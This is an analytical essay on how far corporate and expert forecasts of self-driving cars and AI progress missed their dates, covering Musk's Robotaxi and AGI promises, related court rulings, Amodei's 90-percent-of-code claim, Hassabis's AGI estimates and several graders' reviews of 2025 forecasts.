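Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, is the market leader. In late October, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla had driven more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week, but Waymo was driving seven times as many nationally. By early December, Tesla claimed more than 10 million autonomous miles and Waymo had passed 200 million. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether Tesla's total included supervised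 miles. Tesla had reported nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September, so if the new total is all unsupervised, its cars drove four times as far in nine weeks as in all the months before.

In July 2025 Musk told investors that Robotaxi would cover half of the US population by the end of that year, according to an article republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to the article, Austin was the only city with an active service when the year ended, and every car there still carried a human. Even if Tesla now served everyone in Texas and Florida, it would cover only about a sixth of the US population.

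Tesla has also changed what it promises to owners of its cars. In July 2025 Musk said they would be able to use unsupervised driving in some areas by the end of the year. In October 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, moved the date to the second quarter of 2027. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) explains that owners will have to lend their cars to the Robotaxi network, and that the cars will drive unsupervised only where the network operates. If Tesla meets the new date, the slip ratio will be about 4, but owners will get less than Musk promised in 2025.

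Buyers of a new Cybercab may not have to wait as long. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Tesla has invited selected customers to buy one for personal use, with deliveries planned for December. On a strict reading, this would not meet the 2025 promise, because it does nothing for the Teslas people already own.

According to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026), Elluswamy said that the main obstacles were still technical but might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027. Musk expected Robotaxi to matter to Tesla's results in the second half of 2027, and Tesla to start delivering Optimus, its humanoid robot, to other companies at the end of that year. He had earlier hoped to mass-produce the robot for other companies in 2026.

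### Ford, General Motors and Google

Tesla's competitors also announced dates that were too early. In August 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services in 2021. Ford has not launched such a car. In 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the software, and Argo AI closed.

In November 2017 General Motors told investors that its subsidiary Cruise would launch a large robotaxi service in 2019. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, a slip ratio of about 2.2, but the service covered only part of San Francisco and was much smaller than promised. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

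Google came closest to meeting its predicted date. In September 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, about eight years after his prediction, which gives a slip ratio of about 1.6.

All four companies missed their dates, so much of Musk's error was common to the industry. But the ratios for his promises from 2015 to 2022 were about two to three times those of Google and Cruise. This may be partly because he set a harder goal. Waymo uses laser sensors and detailed maps of each area it serves, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras and wanted its software to work on any road. The comparison also leaves out Ford, whose promise has no finite ratio.

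### Musk's AGI dates

Musk founded xAI in 2023, so his forecasts of AGI since then are partly about his own project. In 2020 he said AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In May 2022 he wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and when he introduced xAI in July 2023 he estimated that superintelligence was five or six years away.

In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026, he predicted that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI forecasts, set the two predictions side by side in a September 2026 post.

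Musk's 2024 forecast gave AI about 21 months to become "smarter than any one human". There is no agreed test for this, but his new date suggests that he doesn't think it has happened yet. On that reading, the slip ratio is at least 1.5, and it will be about 2.2 if the AI he now describes arrives at the end of 2027. The new target is narrower than the old one because it excludes physical work, much as Tesla's new promise to owners excludes most roads.

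In the 28 months between the two forecasts, Musk moved his date back by 24 months, so the wait he expected shrank only from about 21 months to 16. If his date kept moving at that rate, the wait would reach zero after about nine more years. Two forecasts are far too few to support such a prediction, but the pattern resembles the early years of his self-driving promises, when he kept predicting a short wait.

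These forecasts also allow a partial test of whether Musk's optimism was a signal to investors. Between July 2023 and April 2024, he brought his date for AGI forward by about three years, and in May 2024 xAI announced that it had raised 6 billion dollars. A founder trying to impress investors would have had good reason to name an earlier date that spring. But AI had also improved quickly, and surveyed researchers with nothing to sell had brought their dates forward too. Musk's forecasts are also not directly comparable, because in 2022 he gave a date by which he would be surprised not to see AGI, while his 2024 date was closer to a best guess.

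### What an early date is worth to Musk

Musk's companies gain more from a bold date than most companies do. 陈 reports that analysts attribute much of Tesla's market value, about $1.3 trillion in June 2026, to Musk's plans. Tesla earned $787 million in the third quarter, according to Clubic. At that rate, the company was worth about 400 times its annual profit, so most of its value depends on products it has yet to sell in large numbers. A column in Ara (2026) makes the same argument about SpaceX, which hoped for a valuation of $1.8 trillion when it went public.

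Tesla's shares closed at a record 481 dollars in December 2025, about twice their price in March. In *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes the rise partly to Musk's vision of robots and self-driving cars. By then, Musk was weeks from missing the deadlines he had set in July, and investors could see that Robotaxi was nowhere near reaching half the population. They evidently cared more about whether the service might eventually succeed than about the delay.

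Investors may still penalize missed dates. In April 2026 analysts at J.P. Morgan thought investors were losing confidence in Tesla's distant goals, and by June the shares had fallen 14 percent from their peak. Share prices also respond to interest rates, car sales and politics, so these movements can't show how much any one date affected the price.

The promise of self-driving also helps sell cars. In the third quarter of 2026, more than 75 percent of new Teslas in North America came with an FSD subscription, according to Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026). Tesla had 1.75 million active subscriptions worldwide, and more than half of the customers paid monthly. If those monthly customers all paid the US price of 99 dollars a month, Tesla would receive about a billion dollars a year from them. Many of them may like the supervised software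 as it is, so we don't know how much of the money depends on the promise that it will one day drive alone.

The effect on recruitment is harder to measure. An engineer might join Tesla because Musk says it will solve self-driving next year, but she might also join for the pay, or because Tesla has more cars on the road than its rivals.

These rewards give Musk a motive to name early dates, but he doesn't always do so. In January 2026 he warned that early production of the Cybercab and Optimus would be "agonizingly slow". A leader who cared only about the share price would have little reason to say this, although such warnings can also protect a company in court.

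### "I think I do have an issue with time"

Musk has often admitted that he is too optimistic. At Tesla's annual meeting in June 2018, a shareholder asked whether to keep adjusting for "Elon time". "I think I do have an issue with time," Musk replied, according to *Elon Musk Admits Mistakes Caused Tesla’s Model 3 Production Delays* (Wieczner, 2018). He said his dates were when he thought something could happen, and that he was trying to recalibrate.

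He also said that his brother Kimbal used to tell him that the school bus left earlier than it did, so that they would catch it. Musk's story makes him look endearing, but if it is true, he misjudged time long before he had investors to impress. The story also suggests that the dates he gives are closer to best-case dates than to his best guesses. Buehler's students met only 11 percent of their best-case dates for finishing a thesis, so a leader who announces such dates should expect to miss nearly all of them.

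Wieczner counted at least 30 timing predictions at that meeting, and several came true. As Musk had predicted, Tesla was making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by about the end of June, made a profit in the third quarter and unveiled the Model Y in March 2019. The $35,000 Model 3 arrived two months late, and the compact car he expected by mid-2023 never appeared. A shareholder who doubled every timeline would have been wrong about most of these predictions.

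Musk was more accurate about production already under way than about inventions. He first promised 5,000 cars a week by December 2017. When he repeated the goal in June 2018, with less than a month to go, he could see how many cars the factory was making.

### What the courts decided

Courts affect how much a missed date costs Musk. Tesla shareholders sued him and the company over statements about self-driving made between 2019 and 2023, arguing that the statements had kept the share price high while he sold stock. The shareholders put his proceeds at about $39.4 billion (Insurance Journal, 2024).

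A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that she found most of the statements either too general, protected by a rule for forward-looking statements, or not false when Musk made them. On appeal, the shareholders argued that he had needed a higher share price to buy Twitter (Eslinger, *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told*, 2025).

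The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025. Eight of the disputed statements gave dates for full autonomy, and the judges held that at least four of these were clearly opinions. To prove an opinion false, shareholders generally have to show that the speaker didn't honestly hold it, and the shareholders in this case had offered no facts to suggest that Musk disbelieved his dates. The judges added that letters Tesla sent to regulators in late 2020 and 2021 couldn't show that his earlier statements had been false.

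The shareholders also had to give strong grounds for believing that Musk intended fraud or was extremely reckless. The judges thought Tesla's repeated warnings about possible delays weakened that case. They also thought his financial motive was not enough, since he had sold the shares after the bad news came out and may have needed the cash for Twitter. *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, January 2026) reported that the court had refused to rehear the appeal.

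The judges considered only whether the shareholders' complaint was strong enough to proceed. No trial tested what Musk had privately expected, so the ruling doesn't establish that he was sincere. But it does mean that a leader who believes his early date, or whose disbelief nobody can document, risks little in court by giving it, provided that his company also warns of delays. The date is therefore a fairly weak signal of what he believes.

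Musk has faced more serious legal consequences for claims that investors could check immediately than for his deadlines. In 2018 he said he had secured the funding to take Tesla private when he had not, and he and the company paid $40 million to settle with the regulator. He later won an investor lawsuit over the same claim. More recently, a jury found that he had defrauded Twitter shareholders by casting doubt on his agreement to buy the company. He was appealing that verdict in November 2026, according to *Musk Asks 9th Circ. To Toss Twitter Shareholder Fraud Verdict* (Berg, 2026).

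Tesla's customers have had no more success so far. Thousands of Californians wanted to sue together over a claim on Tesla's website that cars built since October 2016 had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. On 16 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that they couldn't, because nothing proved that all of them had seen the claim (Chiem, 2026, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The judges didn't decide whether the claim was true, and buyers can still pursue their cases separately (Boursorama, *Tesla obtient l'annulation d'actions collectives sur ses promesses de conduite autonome*).

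### Whether early dates get more done

Musk's defenders argue that he gets results by setting impossible deadlines. Jon McNeill, Tesla's president from 2015 to 2018, said Musk always set very demanding goals because he believed gradual improvement would never produce a breakthrough. Many investors who have made money from Tesla agree and see the missed deadlines as a way to motivate staff.

Musk's record gives some support to his optimism. Fortune (2016) found that he had already met 12 of the 20 milestones in a 2012 pay plan that ran until 2022. SpaceX built reusable rockets and Tesla made electric cars popular, both of which many people had thought impossible. Musk said in 2019, "Sometimes I'm not on time, but I get it done." That is partly true of robotaxis, since Tesla now carries passengers without a driver while Ford and GM have given up on them.

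But the pay plan allowed ten years, so it is evidence of what Musk's companies can achieve, not of whether early dates helped them. A slip ratio of 4 or 5 means the date allowed only a quarter to a fifth of the time the work needed, a much larger cut than the one that helped Nan and Harter's software teams. If Musk's engineers responded like those teams, they would have achieved more with less extreme dates.

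Musk could also have given his staff a demanding target and his customers a later date. Some customers bought FSD for cars with an older computer, Hardware 3, and in 2023 he promised that these cars would be able to drive themselves. In April 2026 he admitted that they could not, so these customers faced more than a delay. By October Tesla had not announced a clear plan to upgrade their cars.

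## Forecasts by the heads of AI laboratories, 2023 to 2026

The heads of the other leading AI laboratories have announced far fewer dates than Musk, who has announced hundreds. Most of their dates are for AGI and have not yet arrived. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind with Legg and others and ran it until August 2026, by which time it was part of Google. The table lists seven dated claims by these three men or their companies.

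| Claim | Due | Outcome by late 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023: AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2025 to August 2026 | Arguably met | About 1 or less |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met | Disputed |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 | Not yet due | Open |
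| Anthropic, March 2025: AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Falling due | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90 percent of code | June to September 2025 | Missed | At least 2.3 at Anthropic |
| Altman, October 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | About 1 |
| Hassabis, October 2026: AGI | October 2028 to October 2029 | Not yet due | Open |

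Only four of the seven forecasts have reached their deadlines, which is too few to estimate a miss rate. The coding claim is the easiest to check because it has a number and a short deadline, but people have still graded it in several ways.

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made the coding forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025. He thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve. People often repeat the second remark as a firm prediction. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to measure it.

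In *2025 in AI predictions*, one of her yearly reviews of AI forecasts, Taylor marked the claim false "in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines of code as a measure. A short script can print a million lines that nobody needs, so even a complete count would show little about how much programming AI does.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, interpreted the forecast more charitably in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He applied it to Anthropic alone and counted the lines that its staff merge into their shared code. In October 2025, seven months after the forecast, he estimated from public statements and private conversations with employees that AI wrote about half of those lines, though a minority of teams had reached about 90 percent. AI's share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if the count included all useful code, even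 scripts run once and thrown away.

| What counts as "the code" | AI's share | Slip ratio against six months |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged by the most automated teams at Anthropic | About 90% by October 2025 | At most 1.2 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Unclear |
| All code merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | At least 2.3 |
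| All professional software | Unknown | Unknown |

Greenblatt thought the forecast looked substantially worse if Amodei meant the whole industry. He is probably right, because Anthropic's engineers have the easiest access to Claude and strong reasons to use it. But a company that produces routine web applications might have AI write more of its code than one doing original research.

Anthropic's statements were inconsistent. In September 2025, as the six months ran out, Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. A month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of its code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported only the first answer. An Anthropic employee told a conference that the company had reached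 90 percent, which Greenblatt believed was false.

Greenblatt read Amodei's "three to six months" as a 50 percent chance that the prediction would come true within about four and a half months and a 65 percent chance within six. A leader who gives such odds will miss about one time in three, so a single miss isn't damning. Greenblatt estimated that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened. He was more concerned that Amodei had not clearly admitted the error.

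In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, 14 months after the forecast. If the share was still below 90 percent, as the wording suggests, the slip ratio was at least 14 ÷ 6, or 2.3. Greenblatt had expected the company to reach 90 percent after 9 to 15 months, so his more cautious estimate was also about to prove too early. The figure comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude. Anthropic also put the share before February 2025 in the low single digits, so Amodei had correctly expected an enormous change but had expected it too soon.

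John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, set a calendar reminder to check Amodei's forecast after a year, expecting to laugh at it. Instead, he concluded in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be generating more than 90 percent of new lines of code everywhere, because people were using it to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 1,000 lines of new applications, AI's share is 91 percent, although it has replaced none of the programmers' work. Amodei had been talking about jobs when he gave the number, but on Gruber's account the forecast could come true without affecting them much.

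### Agents, interns and machines that match people

Amodei's longer-range claims are harder to grade. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem much like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. Plenty of users would have agreed by 2025, but nobody had settled on a test. An hour's conversation also doesn't reveal some weaknesses that matter at work. Hassabis described several in April 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026): models don't learn from new experience as people do, lose track of details in long conversations, and still make basic errors of logic.

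By January 2025 Amodei was again predicting a wait of two to three years, as he had in 2023, but now for AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". This target was much harder, so these were two forecasts rather than one that slipped, although the repeated wait looks like Musk's habit of giving another short wait after a date has passed.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Taylor quotes its unusually detailed definition. Such a system would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any software that an office worker can, reason on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and act on the physical world through connected equipment. The detail will help people judge the forecast, but they could still disagree if a system meets only some of the conditions or meets one only in part. Greenblatt worried in 2025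 that Anthropic would be slow to admit that its forecast was wrong if the date passed.

Altman's claim about agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, was more hedged. He wrote in January 2025 that the first of them might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The closest thing to a check is *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group judged that general assistants, such as the one OpenAI released in July 2025 for tasks such as booking trips, struggled to find many users. Coding agents did much better. Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than 500 million dollars a year by September, and its use had grown tenfold in three months.

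Altman was therefore right that agents would arrive, at least among programmers. Whether they changed what companies produced is less clear. The AI Futures Project cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, and a later survey in which Anthropic's technical staff typically thought AI had doubled their coding speed. The two results are hard to compare because the trial measured time, the survey relied on impressions, and the tools had improved in between.

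In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. He called this an internal goal and said the company might "totally fail" to reach it, so the date was a partly aspirational plan. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. By OpenAI's own account, the slip ratio is about 1.

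However, OpenAI chose both the definition and the measurements. Help Net Security, a security news site, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but a stricter grader could have decided that OpenAI missed the goal. Altman's original goal didn't include a test that would settle the question. OpenAI's next target, a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, has the same problem.

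OpenAI may also have given at least one date that was too late. In 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was confident of more significant ones only from 2028. By October 2026 it was claiming solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems. If mathematicians confirm a few of the important ones, the 2028 date will have been more than a year too late.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

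Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared company heads' forecasts with everybody else's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He checked forecasts from the previous 18 months against what had happened by October 2026. He used a survey of AI researchers, the *AI 2027* scenario, his own earlier writing and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

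Todd concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company heads were almost the only people who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. By his rule of thumb, someone who took a company head's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That is a slip ratio of 1 to 3. The coding claim's ratio is 2.3 or more, so it may still fall within that range.

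The table lists some of the outsiders' forecasts that Todd discusses and others that the AI Futures Project and the research group Epoch AI have graded. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repairs. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
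|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents (median) | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks solved, end of 2025 | Survey respondents | 62% | 82% |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most of the institute's panel | 3 hours | Reached in April |
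| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

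Todd gave two reasons for his own errors. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Second, he had misread small gains on benchmarks. If the odds that an AI solves a given problem double every four months, a score of 2 percent first rises to 4 percent, which is easy to dismiss, but it reaches about 40 percent after five doublings and about 91 percent after nine. A forecast that added 2 points every four months would have predicted 12 percent and 20 percent.

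The first reason also limits how much the scoring can show. If most of the questions depended on one uncertain trend, anyone who expected that trend to be slower than it was would have been wrong about nearly all of them. Ten such misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same forecasters might have looked too bold with no difference in their skill.

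Todd also had a stake in the result, because readers had accused him of believing the companies' hype in his 2025 article, but he judged himself harshly. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He also credits most forecasters with correctly making the cautious prediction that AI would not yet have had large effects on national output or employment.

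### Stricter graders

Taylor reached nearly the opposite verdict on twelve forecasts about 2025, which came from both well-known people and anonymous accounts. She rated one correct, one partly correct, and the other ten false, likely false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated what AI would do. The correct forecast came from Gary Marcus, who predicted that AI would fail most of the tasks on a list.

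Much of this disagreement arises because the two graders assessed different groups of forecasters. The institute asks its panel fixed questions, so cautious people answer them too. Taylor collected striking statements that people had volunteered, and she warned that people who make such statements are more likely to expect dramatic progress. AI Impacts had found a similar gap between forecasts of human-level AI made in public statements and those made in surveys.

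Pass-or-fail grading explains some of the rest. In 2024, one forecaster, Aidan McLau, gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked this false. If OpenAI's claimed solution holds up, an AI solved one about nine months after McLau's deadline, and the surveyed researchers' median forecast was almost three decades too late. A grader who records only hits and misses would still count McLau's forecast as wrong and, in October 2026, the researchers' forecast as open.

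Other forecasts on her list missed by a wide margin. One person expected AI to score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score was about 37 percent. Another thought that an improved version of Manus, a Chinese AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 moved at roughly 65 percent of the pace described in its scenario, *AI 2027*, which corresponds to a slip ratio of about 1.5. Counting each of the 15 numerical predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent. Seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected, so the group averaged over categories to keep that subject from dominating the result. By October 2026, Todd put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, or a slip ratio of 1.1 to 1.4.

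The scenario was written by people who aren't selling AI, yet it was too early, as the company heads' forecasts were. It described the most likely course of events rather than the median outcome, and since delays can be much longer than early arrivals, such a forecast tends to be too early. Amodei may have been doing something similar when he said three to six months.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found no clear link between expecting human-level AI by 2030 and accurately forecasting 2025 benchmark results. The 421 respondents were mostly readers of an AI newsletter or its posts online, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and a set of machine-learning research problems, somewhat high for SWE-bench Verified, and low for two other tests. Respondents who expected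 human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute has criticized its own panel as strongly as Todd did. It said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel seems to have recognized this. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

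### Why benchmarks can run ahead of the economy

An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated most other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones.

Benchmarks are among the easiest tasks to improve on because they have clear questions and answers that a computer can mark. Engineers can train a model on thousands of similar problems and see at once whether it got better. During 2025 many people in the industry hoped that this training would carry over to work that is harder to mark. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, that year disappointed because the models became much better at mathematics and coding without a matching improvement elsewhere. Epoch AI makes a related point about research, where test problems come with quick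 feedback but real projects involve millions of lines of code.

Employers also need models to succeed more often than a benchmark requires. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would work by themselves for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, estimated that a Claude model released in February 2026 could complete tasks of about 12 hours, but only half the time. At a success rate of 80%, the best systems had reached about three hours by April. Whether Schrittwieser's date was too early or too late therefore depends on how many failures an employer will accept.

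AI that writes 90 percent of an engineer's code makes her far less than ten times as productive, because writing code is only part of her job. Suppose she spends 40 percent of her week writing code and the rest on meetings, design and checking other people's work. If AI does 90 percent of the writing, it frees 36 percent of her week. She can then do her old job in 64 percent of the time, so she is about 1.6 times as productive, or less if she has to check what the AI wrote. Greenblatt guessed that having AI write 90 percent of their code would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

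Revenue is an exception because it is an economic measure that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. Epoch AI traced part of the error for 2025 to an outdated starting figure in the survey. Even with the correct figure of about 6.4 billion dollars, the typical assumption that revenue would double or triple gives at most 19 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, to 30 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reported on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the usual pattern.

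AI companies' revenue can grow fast while their effect on the whole economy stays small. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning 100 billion dollars a year, about a third of one percent of American output of roughly 30 trillion. Customers will pay for a tool that saves them an hour a day long before it lets them close a department. A company head's forecast of rapid sales growth may therefore be too cautious even when the same person's forecast about jobs is much too early.

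### Hassabis's shrinking estimate

In October 2026 Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that AGI was two to three years away. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. News outlets reported the estimate as a sharp cut from his earlier one of three to five years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said.

| When | Estimate | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
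| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| May 2025 | Around 2030 | Around 2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | December 2030 to December 2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, perhaps 2029 | 2029 to 2030 |
| June 2026 | 3 to 5 years | June 2029 to June 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

The May 2025 estimate comes from Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025), and the December 2025 estimate from Tom's Guide. In June 2026 Hassabis said his forecast would be off by at most a year in either direction, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about some of the earlier figures, so it is uncertain how his forecast changed between these dates.

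His date has barely moved since January 2025. The middle of his range was January 2029 then and is April 2029 now, so the wait shortened over those 21 months mainly because time passed. He has brought the date forward only relative to the longer estimates he gave in between, and it is now more than a year earlier than his June estimate. He lengthened his estimate in December 2025, when rivals were promising AGI sooner, which a founder who wanted above all to impress investors would hardly have done.

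### Investors, recruits and governments

At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Hassabis said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity is the point at which machines start to transform the world faster than people can follow. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" and that he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. He said this five months before he gave the estimate of two to three years, so he wasn't admitting that he chose that date for effect.

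Hassabis was also talking about his choice of words, not his forecast. He said in Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we’re at the foothills of the singularity* that he and his colleagues had debated the line, and that he wanted to be "authentic" about what he thought. A speaker can choose a dramatic phrase for something he sincerely believes. But if governments respond to alarm, a leader with a range of dates in mind has some reason to mention the early end of it.

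When a company urges governments to act on its forecast, it can harm its own business, which would make the forecast more credible. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body to which leading laboratories would submit new models for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and perhaps later by law (Business Standard, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*). A leader who privately thought AGI was decades off would have little reason to invite such delays. But Google could bear them more easily than most companies, and it would help shape the rules. By October Hassabis was also warning that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Anthropic also included its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 in a document asking the government to act.

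Most sceptics suspect that early dates are meant to impress investors. One reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a version of Todd's 2025 article posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that it opened with the opinions of company heads, who the reader thought almost have to overstate things for their investors. The incentive is clear, but its effect on particular dates is hard to find. If a company is always raising money, critics can attribute any of its forecasts to that motive, but they have no period without fundraising for comparison. Anthropic, for example, announced a funding round of 3.5 billion dollars a week before Amodei's coding forecast and one of 13 billion six months after it.

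Hassabis's case counts slightly against the investor explanation. In October 2026 he predicted an earlier date than in his other forecasts that year, although he had less need to win over funders than at any other time in 2026. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also leads, had raised 2.1 billion dollars in May. In August he gave up the daily running of DeepMind and became chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). However, he still works for a company whose share price depends on AI.

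Missed dates have so far done these leaders little harm. Anthropic's annualised revenue was around 65 billion dollars by September 2026, by Todd's figures, so an investor who bought its shares after the coding forecast had no reason to mind that the 90 percent was late. Advertising can also help a reputation survive misses. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the example of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods didn't work especially well but who heavily advertised the forecasts that had come true.

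There is little evidence on whether early dates attract recruits. Engineers who want to work on the most important technology of their lifetimes may prefer a laboratory that expects to finish it soon. People who already work there can check such claims better than outsiders can, yet the Anthropic employee who repeated the 90 percent figure in public seems to have believed it. If so, a company's own staff can come to believe its early dates, including the staff who give its head information for his next forecast.

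Sincere belief explains the company heads' forecasts at least as well as a wish to please an audience does. They saw unreleased models and knew how quickly their own engineers were adopting them, so they had reason to expect more than outsiders did. On most questions that have been settled, the outsiders' forecasts were less accurate. The company heads' errors were mainly about timing. The planning fallacy would lead well-informed people to make such errors, but leaders who moved their honest estimates earlier to please investors would make much the same ones.

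Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to state in a formal document what share of its code AI writes and exactly how it measured this, because he trusts the company's precise written claims much more than Amodei's remarks in interviews. He also asked for forecasts of the next 3 to 12 months with clear tests. He promised to praise any company head who made them, because he feared that articles like his would make leaders stop giving dates.
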